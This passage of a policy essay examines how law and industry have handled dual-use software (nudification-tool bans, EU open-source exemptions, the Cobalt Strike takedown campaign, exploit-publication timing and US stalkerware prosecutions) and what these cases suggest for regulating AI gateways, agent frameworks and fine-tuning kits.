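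In December 2025 the government said it would also ban the creation and supply of nudification tools, which make a person in a photograph appear naked. The following month, during the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, ministers said they would put this ban in the same bill. An offence limited to tools made for nudification would cover an undressing program such as DeepNude but not a general fine-tuning kit.

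EU institutions have moved in the same direction. In June 2025 the European Parliament backed extending criminal law to AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse crimes, a phrase also used in the Budapest Convention. In March 2026 both the Parliament and the member states' governments supported adding the creation of non-consensual sexual images to the AI Act's banned practices. The Parliament's version exempted systems with effective safeguards against this. Under that version, a maintainer's safeguards could affect whether a system is lawful, whereas under *Cox* a provider's failure to prevent misuse does not by itself make it liable.

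California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, extends the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes to people who knowingly help or recklessly aid and abet others in making or sharing them. It also covers any company whose services enable a deepfake pornography service (a website or application whose primary purpose is making such material) to keep operating. The law presumes a company is liable if it is still serving such a customer 30 days after receiving evidence of what the customer does. Victims can claim up to $50,000 for a violation, or $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

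AB 621 resembles the position that duties grow with knowledge. A company that supports an open-source image program under contract would have a month to drop a customer after seeing proof that it runs an undressing site. A volunteer who only publishes the program has a good argument that they don't provide the site with a service. It is less clear how a court would treat a code host that stores the site's own software, because the site may depend on the host every day.

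### Open-source exemptions in European law

Three broader EU laws exempt some open-source software, with exceptions that depend on risk or money. The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans, or have transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images. An open-source nudification program would therefore lose the exemption if the ban became law. Gateways are mostly outside the Act because a program that only passes requests along is probably not an AI system. Providers of very capable general-purpose models must meet the Act's rules on systemic risk even if they publish the models openly.

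The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software sold in the EU. It doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, or people who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, such as foundations, are "open-source software stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, but they don't face fines. A company that sells a version of its own open-source program has the full duties of a manufacturer.

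Since September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. If thieves again inserted a credential-stealing program into a gateway like LiteLLM, its manufacturer would probably have to report it. The Act protects people from insecure software but does little for people harmed by those who run it, so the manufacturer would not have to report that a relay was reselling access through a copy that worked normally.

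The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, so the "as is" clause of a standard licence would not protect it. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's code into a commercial product and the code makes the product defective, the company is liable, but the volunteer is not.

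A woman whose colleague made a fake nude of her with a paid application could try to claim under the directive. She would have to show that the image caused her medically recognised harm and that the application was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker would probably reply that the application worked as intended. She would have a much better answer if a ban on nudification tools required a safeguard that the maker had left out.

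## What offensive-security tools show

Offensive-security tools imitate attackers so that defenders can test their systems. Security professionals published such tools long before language models could operate them, and criminals have used them for almost as long. Their history is therefore much better evidence than that of AI tools on whether publishing software that attackers want does more harm than good, and whether its makers can limit the harm.

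### Free tools and vetted sales

Metasploit is a collection of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. HD Moore started it in 2003. The security company Rapid7 now owns it, gives away the main version under a permissive open-source licence and sells an extended one. A hospital's security staff can use an exploit to check whether a vendor's patch for a flaw has worked, and an intruder can use the same exploit against a hospital that hasn't installed the patch. Rapid7 doesn't vet people who download the free version. Its main restraint is that, when its own researchers find a flaw, it normally gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing details.

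Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, released Mimikatz in 2011 to show that Windows kept users' passwords in memory, where an intruder who controlled the machine could read them. Microsoft had not treated this as a serious flaw, but two years later it released a version of Windows that no longer kept the passwords there by default. Delpy's release probably contributed to that change. But in 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that used code derived from Mimikatz to spread through company networks and caused billions of dollars in damage. Delpy has kept Mimikatz public, with rules for detecting it alongside the code.

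Sliver is a tool for controlling computers after breaking into them. The security company Bishop Fox released it as open source in 2019, and in 2021 British and American agencies reported that Russia's foreign intelligence service was using it. Bishop Fox still lets anyone download it.

Cobalt Strike does a similar job, but its owner, Fortra, sells it. A tester installs a small program called Beacon on a computer inside the client's network and sends it commands from a control server. Fortra vets buyers and requires them to follow usage restrictions. Criminals get around this by stealing older versions and cracking them, which means removing the licence checks.

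Chetan Nayak, who sells a competing product called Brute Ratel, also vets buyers. In 2022 he said that a customer's employee had leaked a copy and that he had revoked the licence. A cracked version was circulating on criminal forums within months.

Vetting didn't keep Cobalt Strike from criminals. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* describes a survey in which the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 malicious control servers in 2020. Cobalt Strike accounted for 1,441 of them and Metasploit, which anyone could download for free, for 1,122. Some criminals who wanted Cobalt Strike may have failed to get it, but the survey couldn't count them.

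Vetting also excluded some defenders. A critic quoted in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) complained that Cobalt Strike's previous owner had restricted purchases by cybersecurity vendors, which write software to detect it. But selling the program later proved useful, because every copy outside the customer list was illegal and the owner could go to court over it.

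### The campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

By 2023 ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, were routinely using cracked copies of the security-testing tool Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware families that used these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy. Criminals had also used cracked copies against Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica. Microsoft estimated elsewhere that hackers had used them to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

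Microsoft and Fortra went to court with Health-ISAC, through which healthcare providers share information about threats. On 31 March 2023 the federal court for the Eastern District of New York allowed them to disrupt the infrastructure behind the cracked copies. When they found a control server, they could notify its host and the relevant national response team, which would help take it offline so that infected computers stopped receiving commands. The plaintiffs didn't know who the criminals were, but they could make copyright claims because the cracked copies contained altered Fortra and Microsoft code.

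Fortra also changed Cobalt Strike to block the methods that criminals had used to crack older versions, and asked file-sharing sites to remove copies. Microsoft expected the criminals to try to rebuild, so the partners planned to continue the work.

Police forces joined in during the last week of June 2024, when Britain's National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus, which targeted 690 instances of unlicensed Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. The police took down some servers themselves and notified providers about others. By the end of the week, 593 of the 690 (86%) were offline.

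Fortra said in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, an update written shortly before the second anniversary of the court order, that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 internet domains. On average, they were taking down servers within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide.

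Fortra gave neither the number of copies it started from nor its method of counting, and it has a commercial interest in the campaign's success. Other companies have counted different things:

| Source | What it counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortra | Unauthorised copies seen in use | 2023 level | 80% lower in 2025 |
| Mandiant | Share of its investigations involving Beacon | 28% in 2021 | 2% in 2025 |
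| Recorded Future | Cobalt Strike's share of control servers for offensive-security tools | about two-thirds in 2024 | over half in 2025 |
| Bridewell | Internet addresses linked to Cobalt Strike during the year | no comparable figure | over 6,000 in 2025 |

The Mandiant figures come from *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response business. They support Fortra's claim that criminals use the program much less, but they also show that the decline began before the court order. Beacon's share had already fallen to 15% in 2022, then fell to 10% in 2023 and 5% in 2024, so the decline continued at roughly the same pace after the order. The campaign may have kept the decline going, but improved detection probably explains much of it. In November 2022, for example, Google published rules for recognising the older versions of Cobalt Strike that criminals tended to have, without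 flagging the current version that paying customers used.

The server counts are less encouraging. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) attributes Cobalt Strike's smaller share partly to a slight fall in detections and partly to Recorded Future tracking more tools. The *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* from Bridewell, a British security company, found no sign that any competitor had displaced Cobalt Strike. These counts may include servers run by licensed testers, and Bridewell's total rises each time a criminal moves to a new address. Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that organisations hire it to investigate, so they are better evidence of serious attacks than of how many criminals have the program.

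### Whether attackers changed tools

Some attackers switched, but no single tool replaced Cobalt Strike. The malware that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 appeared in only 3.2% of its investigations, compared with 28% for Beacon four years earlier. Mandiant also describes groups that avoid custom malware and use programs already installed on a victim's network, which leaves less evidence.

Bridewell ranked Sliver second to Cobalt Strike and reported that it was gaining ground. It also noted interest in Brute Ratel, Havoc and the newer AdaptixC2 framework. In Recorded Future's ranking, however, Sliver lost fifth place to RedGuard, whose share rose from about 2% to 5%. Counting methods may explain part of the disagreement, because Recorded Future keeps adding ways to detect tools and warns that this makes yearly comparisons imperfect.

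Most of the 20 tools Recorded Future detected most often are at least partly open source. An attacker who loses a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike can therefore download a free substitute whose makers have no customer list to check. The campaign still delayed criminals and forced some to learn new software, but none of these figures measures whether hospitals suffered fewer attacks as a result.

### Which groups use published attack code

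People in the security industry had long argued from experience about whether to publish offensive code. In *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, tried to collect data by looking for pieces of open-source offensive tools inside known malware.

Compiling the same source code in different ways can produce different machine code, so Litvak built a program that compiled dozens of offensive libraries in many ways and extracted the resulting patterns. He then searched for these patterns in a database of malware samples, many of which security companies had already attributed to particular groups. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from published reports, while *Malware gangs love open source* (2020) gives a total of 129.

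Criminals and state groups both used the code. They most often borrowed libraries for hiding a program inside another program's memory, and tools for controlling a computer remotely. Litvak sorted the users by skill:

- The least skilled copied code without understanding it, and often left in text that gave away its origin.
- A more capable group, mostly criminals, understood the tools and adapted them.
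- The most sophisticated, often state-sponsored, built open-source parts into their own toolsets or used published frameworks sparingly.

Criminals used public hacking tools to save money, since a gang has fewer programmers than a government. Turla, a Russian state group, used them to keep its own malware secret. It had used Metasploit for the first stage of its attacks for two years, and if an attack failed, investigators found only the remains of a program that anyone could have used.

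Litvak's study is good evidence that publication supplies attackers with code they use. It can't show how much harm publication adds, because he studied malware, had no comparable data on defenders, and couldn't tell which groups would have written or bought equivalent code. He acknowledged that nobody had hard data on the benefits. He was most doubtful about publishing remote-control frameworks, which give an intruder nearly everything needed for the next break-in.

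His own work also provided an argument for publication. Because the code was public, he could study it and write detection rules based on the code itself, which is harder to disguise than the text inside a program. Intezer searched for malware that used one open-source library and found tools belonging to the North Korean group Lazarus, which security products had almost entirely missed. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* notes that well-known public code has high detection rates when attackers use it unmodified.

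### Whether publishing exploits brings attacks forward

An exploit is easier to study than a whole framework because it has a publication date. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* compares exploits' publication dates with the dates of attacks. Kenna, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, paid the Cyentia Institute to analyse 59,695 flaws that entered the main public catalogue between 2017 and 2020. The researchers had scans from nearly 500 organisations and attack data from several sources, including Fortinet, a large maker of network security equipment.

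Attackers used only 3.7% of the flaws, and exploit code existed for 6.5%. When someone published exploit code before the vendor released a patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier relative to the patch date. The researchers tested two ways early publication might still help defenders.

Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when exploit code was published before the patch, compared with 53 when the patch came first, so early publication did not appear to speed up fixes. Detection rules also came out more slowly when the exploit came first, and less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity fell on the day a rule became available. Both findings count against the possibility that attacks appeared to start earlier because security companies detected them sooner. The researchers concluded that early publication helps attackers.

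An earlier Kenna Security volume, on 473 exploited flaws from 2019, found a similar pattern. Attackers were ahead of defenders for nine of the 15 months it covered, and for 12 of the 15 when the exploit came before the patch.

The researchers say they ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but they counted from the release of each patch, so slow patches could account for some of that time. Suppose two flaws become public on 1 January and attackers begin using both on 1 April. One vendor releases a patch on 1 January. The other takes until 1 March, and someone publishes an exploit for that flaw in February. Counted from the patch, attacks begin after 90 days on the first flaw and after 31 days on the second. The second looks 59 days faster, although attackers started on both the same day.

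The study also compared attacked flaws that had published exploit code with those that didn't. The flaws with published code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs remotely on a victim's machine, the difference was almost 30-fold. But researchers prefer to write exploits for flaws that are easy to use, very damaging and found in popular software, and attackers would want those anyway. Some researchers also publish an exploit because attacks have already begun. The difference is too large to ignore, but publication alone doesn't explain it.

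Mandiant's analysts studied 138 flaws from 2023 that attackers had used and found no consistent correlation between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers had used 97 of the flaws before a patch existed, which left a small sample of 41 first exploited after the patch.

Both findings could be right. Mandiant looked mainly at when attackers first used a flaw, and a skilled group that discovers a flaw doesn't need anyone to publish code for it. Kenna also measured how far attacks spread afterwards, when ready-made code should matter most. Its earlier volume found that three-quarters of exploited flaws were used against fewer than one in 11,000 organisations within six months, so defenders usually have time to protect most potential victims after the first attack.

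The strongest case for publishing exploits is that defenders need them to test their systems. Kenna's study of repair times compared early with late publication, so it couldn't show how well defenders would manage without any exploit code. Security teams can run exploits to find machines where a patch failed and to persuade managers that a flaw is real, but these uses seldom require the code to be public before a patch exists. The evidence supports delaying publication much better than it supports banning it.

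### Norms for publishing attack tools

Most security researchers now practise coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the vendor, agree a deadline and publish the details once a patch is available or the deadline has passed. The deadline matters because vendors used to ignore reports. Cyentia Institute's *I once called vuln researchers NVPs. Are they MVPs instead?* distinguishes disclosing a flaw from releasing an exploit for it. It argues that disclosure now works much better than it used to, and that the remaining dispute is about working exploits.

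Some researchers also delay publishing technical details after the patch comes out. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. In 2021 it began withholding technical details for another 30 days if the vendor met the deadline. Kenna supported the change because organisations are slow to install patches. Kenna's earlier volume found that they generally needed a month to fix half of their vulnerable machines.

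Many researchers don't wait that long. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them. Half of those exploits appeared within two days, though the average was 91 days because some took much longer. GitHub's rules, which changed after the dispute over the Exchange code, let researchers decide when to publish.

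Delaying the release of exploit code also helps less than it used to, because many attacks now begin before a patch exists. Mandiant estimates that attackers first used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch in 2018, but seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). A delay can't prevent those first attacks, but it can still keep less capable criminals from joining in while organisations install the patch.

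Another norm is to make a tool easy to detect. Litvak advised authors to put unusual values in their code so that defenders could recognise it. His example was Mimikatz, which can forge the tickets that Windows networks use to verify identity. By default, the forgeries last ten years, far longer than genuine tickets. A skilled attacker would change this setting, but the copy-and-paste users in Litvak's study often wouldn't. Some makers also publish detection rules. After thieves stole the security company FireEye's testing tools in 2020, the company released more than 300 countermeasures so that others could block the tools.

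Tools that are easy to detect make security tests less realistic. A client who hires testers to find out whether its staff would notice a careful intruder learns little if every security product recognises the testers' software. Testers can change the defaults, which is a small burden compared with the benefit to everyone else of easier detection.

### The Wassenaar dispute

Governments have also tried to control exports of these tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods among about 40 countries. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members extended these controls to systems for creating and controlling "intrusion software" and to the technology for developing such software.

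When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015 to implement the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software, security companies and researchers objected strongly. The definition was so broad that a researcher might have needed a licence to send a foreign vendor proof of a flaw in its own product. The United States renegotiated the controls, and in 2017 the Arrangement's members exempted information shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. US rules with a wide exception for legitimate security work took effect in 2022.

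The dispute showed how easily a rule about what software can do may restrict people trying to fix software. The controls also generally don't cover publicly available software, so Cobalt Strike's customers must follow export rules, while people who download Sliver mostly don't have to. Fortra has since joined the Pall Mall Process, a newer international effort to regulate commercial hacking tools. That effort will have the same difficulty with free tools.

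### What carries over to AI gateways and agent frameworks

Detectable defaults would also work well in AI tools. A gateway could include its name and version in each request it sends to a model provider. This would not harm a hospital or university using the gateway, and a provider that saw hundreds of people's traffic arriving through a gateway on a personal subscription would have a reason to investigate. Relay operators could delete the label, and the more skilled ones would. An agent framework could likewise mark its network traffic so that staff at a company under attack could recognise it quickly.

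The agents may weaken this measure. Many people in Litvak's lowest group left identifying text in their code because they didn't understand the code, but a language model can read it and remove whatever identifies it. Framework authors should still use recognisable defaults, because an attacker has to think of changing them, but they should expect the benefit to shrink.

Delayed release suits agent frameworks better than gateways. When a framework includes an exploit for a particular flaw, its maintainers can wait until users have had time to install the patch, as Project Zero does. The delay protects users less if an agent can work out an exploit from the patch. A gateway that pools accounts doesn't depend on a flaw with a known fix date, so its maintainers have no patch to wait for.

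The argument that defenders need the same code as attackers also applies to agent frameworks. Testers can use HexStrike and Strix as they use Metasploit, and a company that never runs such an agent against its own systems may learn what the agent can find only when an intruder uses one. This argument isn't needed to justify gateways, because most of their lawful users aren't doing security testing.

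The method used against Cobalt Strike is the hardest to transfer. Fortra could call a copy unauthorised because it had sold all the authorised ones, and its notices to hosting companies depended on that. The maintainers of One API have given everyone, including relay operators, permission to run their program. A relay's copy is therefore authorised, and a host that receives a complaint needs other evidence of wrongdoing, such as stolen keys. If the maintainers began selling to vetted customers, relay operators could keep using the existing version, as criminals did with old copies of Cobalt Strike, and wouldn't have to crack it.

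## What stalkerware shows

Stalkerware is software that secretly monitors another person's device. Its sellers have often argued that only customers are responsible for how they use it. In the United States, regulators and prosecutors have rejected that defence several times, so stalkerware is the clearest precedent for holding the maker of a tool responsible as well as its users.

### How covert monitoring works

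The buyer usually needs a few minutes alone with the other person's phone to install stalkerware. The program then copies messages, photographs and locations to the seller's server, and the buyer reads them on a website. One app, StealthGenie, also let buyers switch on the phone's microphone and listen to conversations within 15 feet, according to the Justice Department's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App*.

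Parents and employers can lawfully use programs that collect much of the same information as stalkerware. The main difference is whether the person being watched knows about it. A delivery firm can tell its drivers that it tracks their work phones and remind them with an icon on the screen. Stalkerware hides itself. MPR News' *Smartphones are used to stalk, control domestic abuse victims* (2014) includes a photograph of the app mSpy labeled "android.sys.process", which most people would take for part of the phone's own software. Someone unaware of the program won't know to remove it or to avoid calling a shelter from that phone.

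*Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compared 20 parental-control apps from the Google Play Store with 20 that parents had to install from elsewhere. The apps from outside the store tended to hide on the child's phone and lacked safeguards against misuse, and eight of them matched known signs of stalkerware. All 40 had the same stated purpose, so the label "parental control" is a poor guide to how an app behaves.

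Some hidden programs are legitimate. An anti-theft app may hide from a thief, but the phone's owner installed it and knows it is there. A sensible test is therefore whether a program hides from the person it watches.

### Most of the apps have another purpose

*The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, published in 2018 by Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues, was the first detailed study of software for spying on a partner. The researchers searched the web and app stores automatically and used machine learning to pick out apps that could be dangerous in an abusive relationship. They found several hundred. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were dual-use apps, such as child-safety or anti-theft apps, that an abuser could easily use to spy on a partner. Some developers of dual-use apps encouraged this through advertisements, blogs and customer support. The antivirus programs that the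 researchers tested did not identify the dual-use apps as a threat.

This study shows that most of the suitable tools an abuser could find are dual-use. People sometimes cite it as evidence about the tools abusers actually use, but counting apps doesn't reveal which ones abusers install. A few overt spyware programs could account for much of the spying.

Almansoori and colleagues later collected more than 51,000 apps from the Play Store, using searches in 15 languages and 27 countries. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of Android's defences against stalkerware, reports that they identified 854 dual-use apps (1.6% of those collected), while *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* gives the number as 3,988 out of 51,868 (7.7%). Anyone quoting either figure should check how it was reached.

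*The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) studied five online forums where people discussed watching their partners, three of them about infidelity. It found that abusers also break into accounts and trick people into revealing information. For *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019), Havron, Freed and colleagues gave 44 survivors in-person help with their devices and accounts. They found compromised accounts and unsafe settings as well as possible spyware. An abuser who knows a partner's password may not need an app, which limits what rules about apps can achieve.

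Roundy, Bermaimon Mendelberg and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks*, found a wider range of apps, including some for harassment, impersonation and fraud, and some that victims used to defend themselves.

In response to this research, Google restricted advertising on searches related to spying on a partner after the 2018 study, and removed more than 800 apps that Roundy and colleagues had reported. In 2020 it banned advertisements for products that track someone without their authorisation. It also changed the Play Store's rules to require that monitoring apps be for parents or employers, not present themselves as a way to spy, and show a persistent notification to the person monitored. Google could therefore assess an app by examining it, without knowing how customers used it.

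### The law on secret interception devices

Congress passed the main American statute, section 2512 of the federal criminal code, in 1968. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it is a crime to make, possess or sell a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, if the device has moved or will move in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Phone companies and government agencies are exempt in the normal course of their work.

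The Justice Department's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* explains that Congress meant the law to cover a microphone disguised as a wristwatch, a tie clip or a martini olive, but not the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events. Directional microphones can also pick up private conversations, but they aren't disguised.

The statute also bans advertising any device as a tool for secret interception, even if its main use is ordinary. A shop may therefore sell a normal voice recorder but breaks the law if it advertises the recorder as a way to bug a spouse.

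### StealthGenie

Hammad Akbar, whose company InvoCode sold StealthGenie, was the first person convicted in the United States over the sale of a phone spyware app. Prosecutors said he and others had designed the app to avoid detection by the phone's user. InvoCode's business plan listed people who suspected a partner of cheating as the target market, and its website appealed to them with testimonials that prosecutors said were invented.

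The Hacker News' *FBI Arrested CEO of 'StealthGenie' for Selling Spyware Apps* (2014) reports that StealthGenie's business plan expected 65% of buyers to be people who suspected a partner of cheating. This was a sales forecast, though reports sometimes present it as the share of actual users. It is still unusually good evidence of intent, because sellers rarely write down how much their business depends on abuse.

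Akbar made a version of the argument that only the misuser is responsible. In a 2011 email quoted in the ABA Journal's *Maker of eavesdropping and surveillance app indicted*, he wrote that customers "assume all responsibility" when they buy the product. He pleaded guilty in November 2014, paid a $500,000 fine and, VOA reported, had to give the source code to the government. A judge later made a temporary shutdown of the app, StealthGenie, permanent. Prosecutors also pursued users. According to the Justice Department, a Californian named Nyunt pleaded guilty in a separate case that involved possessing StealthGenie and two similar programs.

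### The Retina-X and SpyFone orders

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, settled a civil case against Retina-X, which had sold more than 15,000 subscriptions to three monitoring apps. Retina-X stated in its policies that the apps were for monitoring children and employees. The FTC alleged that each app showed an icon on the monitored phone by default, but that the company told buyers how to remove it and did nothing to check their purposes.

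*Retina-X Studios, LLC; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (Federal Register, 2019), the FTC's analysis of its settlement with the company, lists five alleged violations. The first was selling stalkerware without taking reasonable steps to ensure lawful use. Three concerned false promises about data security, and the last concerned children's data. A hacker had broken into the company's storage twice.

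Retina-X could keep selling monitoring software on these conditions:

- The software must not bypass the phone's security protections.
- The buyer must state in writing that the use is lawful, and prove that they are an authorised user on the monitored phone's service account.
- The phone must show an icon with the product's name, which only a parent may remove, and only from their own child's phone.

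The company also had to delete the data it had collected and submit to security assessments every two years for 20 years.

The written statement is a weak safeguard because a stalker can lie. The account check is better, but a husband who pays for the family's phone plan would pass it while spying on his wife. The icon is the only condition that helps her directly, because it lets her see that the program is there, whatever he told the seller.

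Two years later, the FTC was harsher with SpyFone, barring the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. The FTC (2021) alleged that SpyFone gave buyers instructions for hiding the app, and that a hacker had obtained data about some 2,200 people. SpyFone had to delete the data it had collected illegally and notify the owners of monitored phones. Malwarebytes' *FTC bans SpyFone and its CEO from continuing to sell stalkerware* (2021) called this a much firmer stance than the 2019 settlement.

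Zuckerman asked the FTC in June 2025 to cancel or relax the order, because SpyFone had closed and the rules burdened his new businesses. The FTC refused that December. It noted that the app had appeared in the phone's settings as "System Service" to "be more stealthy", and that Zuckerman's other businesses had failed to meet the order's security requirements in 2023. About 21 of the 27 public comments opposed his request.

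### pcTattletale

Bryan Fleming of Michigan sold pcTattletale, which recorded video of everything a person did on their phone or computer. In a promotional video, he told viewers that the partner whose phone they put it on "won't be able to see it". Suzanne Smalley reports in The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* that Department of Homeland Security investigators began examining pcTattletale and more than 100 other websites in June 2021.

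When an undercover agent posed as a marketer, Fleming sent the agent banners advertising a "#1 catch a cheater spy app". The agent then posed as a woman who wanted to monitor her boyfriend, and Fleming offered to help with the installation. In 2019, a real customer had worried that her boyfriend would notice the charge on a card statement, and Fleming told her it could appear as a "generic computer scan".

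The pcTattletale website warned customers not to use the program illegally, but the warning did little to protect Fleming because his advertisements and emails encouraged illegal use. He pleaded guilty in January 2026 to one count under section 2512. That April, a San Diego judge sentenced him to supervised release, a $5,000 fine and the one day he had already spent in custody, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*.

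heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* reports that the guidelines suggested up to six months in prison, and that no victim submitted a statement about the effects of the crime. The lack of statements may have contributed to the light sentence. It may also be a result of the crime itself, since people who never discovered the program could not have known they were victims.

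| Product | How it hid | How the maker treated buyers' purposes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthGenie | Most phone users could not detect it | Planned to sell mainly to suspicious partners | Guilty plea, $500,000 fine, permanent shutdown |
| Retina-X's three apps | Buyers got instructions for removing the icon | Named lawful uses but checked nothing | Sales allowed under conditions |
| SpyFone | Appeared as "System Service" | Took no reasonable steps to ensure lawful use | Ban from the surveillance business |
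| pcTattletale | Maker promised that the person watched would not see it | Advertised to suspicious partners and helped them | Guilty plea, one day in custody, $5,000 fine |

The entries for Retina-X and SpyFone describe allegations that the companies settled. All four makers sold a program that could be hidden from the person being monitored. None of the cases depended on the share of use that was abusive, so the FTC did not have to find out how many of Retina-X's 15,000 subscriptions went to worried parents. The charges against Retina-X and SpyFone also covered poor security, but that would be a violation for any company that held such data and promised to protect it.

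### What enforcement and detection achieved

In 2019 antivirus companies, EFF and groups that help victims of domestic violence founded the Coalition Against Stalkerware. Its members agreed on a definition that covers programs that monitor someone without their consent and without a clear, persistent notice. This gave antivirus companies a reason to flag commercial products that they had often ignored because the seller was a registered business and the buyer had installed them deliberately. Detection alone can't solve the problem, because an abuser may notice that the program has stopped reporting, so victims often need advice before they remove it.

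The market may have shrunk a little. A test by the laboratory AV-Comparatives and Eva Galperin, EFF's director of cybersecurity, found 17 stalkerware products in 2025, compared with 20 in 2021. Galperin expects Fleming's conviction to discourage sellers in the United States, but many others operate abroad. She also said that very few companies have faced consequences.

A drop of three in the number of products is weak evidence that spying has fallen. One product might have more customers than the other 16 together, and a seller can close one brand and open another. Sellers can also market the same functions as child safety tools. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* cites research that found several apps advertised for monitoring children that also promoted spying on partners. Bans on advertising encourage this relabelling because they make it riskier to describe a spying app honestly than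 to call it a child safety tool.

Figures on victims are no better. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites an American survey from 2016 and 2017 in which 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men reported that a partner had stalked them at some time, with or without software. IAPP's *FTC enforces COPPA Rule in Retina-X settlement* reports that an FTC commissioner cited a 2014 study in which 85% of domestic-violence shelters had helped someone whose abuser tracked them by GPS. A shelter with one such client counts the same as one with a hundred, and the study predates nearly all of the enforcement.

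Even one seller's size can be hard to establish. A hacker who broke into pcTattletale in 2024 said it had 138,000 customers, but Fleming told the court that he gained about 1,200 a year. The hacker's number might include people who registered and never paid, and Fleming had reason to understate his. The break-in also seems to have done more than the prosecution to stop the business. Although police arrested Fleming in December 2022, heise online reports that he closed pcTattletale only after the 2024 breach.

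### Open-source monitoring projects

All four cases concerned companies that charged for their products and ran the servers that stored the victims' data. The companies therefore had more control than a maintainer has, and could have cut off a customer or warned a victim at any time. None of the cases tested whether an unpaid author who publishes monitoring code is liable.

The text of section 2512 covers making and possessing a device, even without a sale, and the Justice Department says that a "device" includes parts from which someone could readily assemble one. A prosecutor could argue that source code for a hidden phone monitor fits that description. The programmer could reply that code is not a device, and that publishing it is speech. Akbar and Fleming both pleaded guilty, so neither case produced a trial verdict on how far the statute extends to software. The FTC's approach is even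 harder to apply to a volunteer, because the agency regulates commercial conduct and a volunteer has no buyers to question.

A host can judge this without waiting for a court. Some of the evidence used to convict Fleming came from private emails and an undercover purchase, but similar evidence about an open-source project is often public. Anyone can check whether the project's instructions explain how to hide the program from the phone's user, whether its page mentions cheating partners, and how its maintainers answer people who ask for help with spying.

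### Applying the test to AI tools

Two of the things that counted against stalkerware makers, concealment and marketing, can be checked in the product and its public materials. How people use a phone monitor or an AI gateway can't be checked that way. This is a strong argument for judging AI tools by their features and how their makers present them.

Concealment is a more reliable sign than marketing. A seller can easily replace "catch a cheating spouse" with "keep your family safe", but an app that reveals itself to the person being watched loses what made it useful to a stalker. For gateways, the closest parallel is a feature that hides from the model provider that traffic is being resold.

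Judging agent frameworks takes more care because penetration testers can use stealth legitimately. The client's security staff may not know about a test, but the organisation that owns the systems has agreed to it. A stealth function is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, but an offer to help customers enter systems without the owner's permission is strong evidence.

The concealment test is of little use for fine-tuning kits. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague never touches her phone, so the program doesn't need features that hide it from her. The relevant question is whether she agreed, which a host can't tell from the kit's code. Marketing is still a useful sign. A page that promises to undress any woman from a photograph shows the kit's purpose as plainly as Fleming's banners did. A host has no such evidence if the page mentions only illustration, even if some of the kit's users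 make the same images.

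## What happens after a project is taken down

When a host removes a project, people who already have the program keep it, and any of them can publish it elsewhere. Whether abuse falls depends on what people do next. Some would-be abusers give up when the link is dead. People who have the program lose its updates and a place to ask for help, and other programmers may decide not to publish anything similar. But news of a removal also draws attention to the program, the project may move to a host with no rules, and lawful users lose it too.

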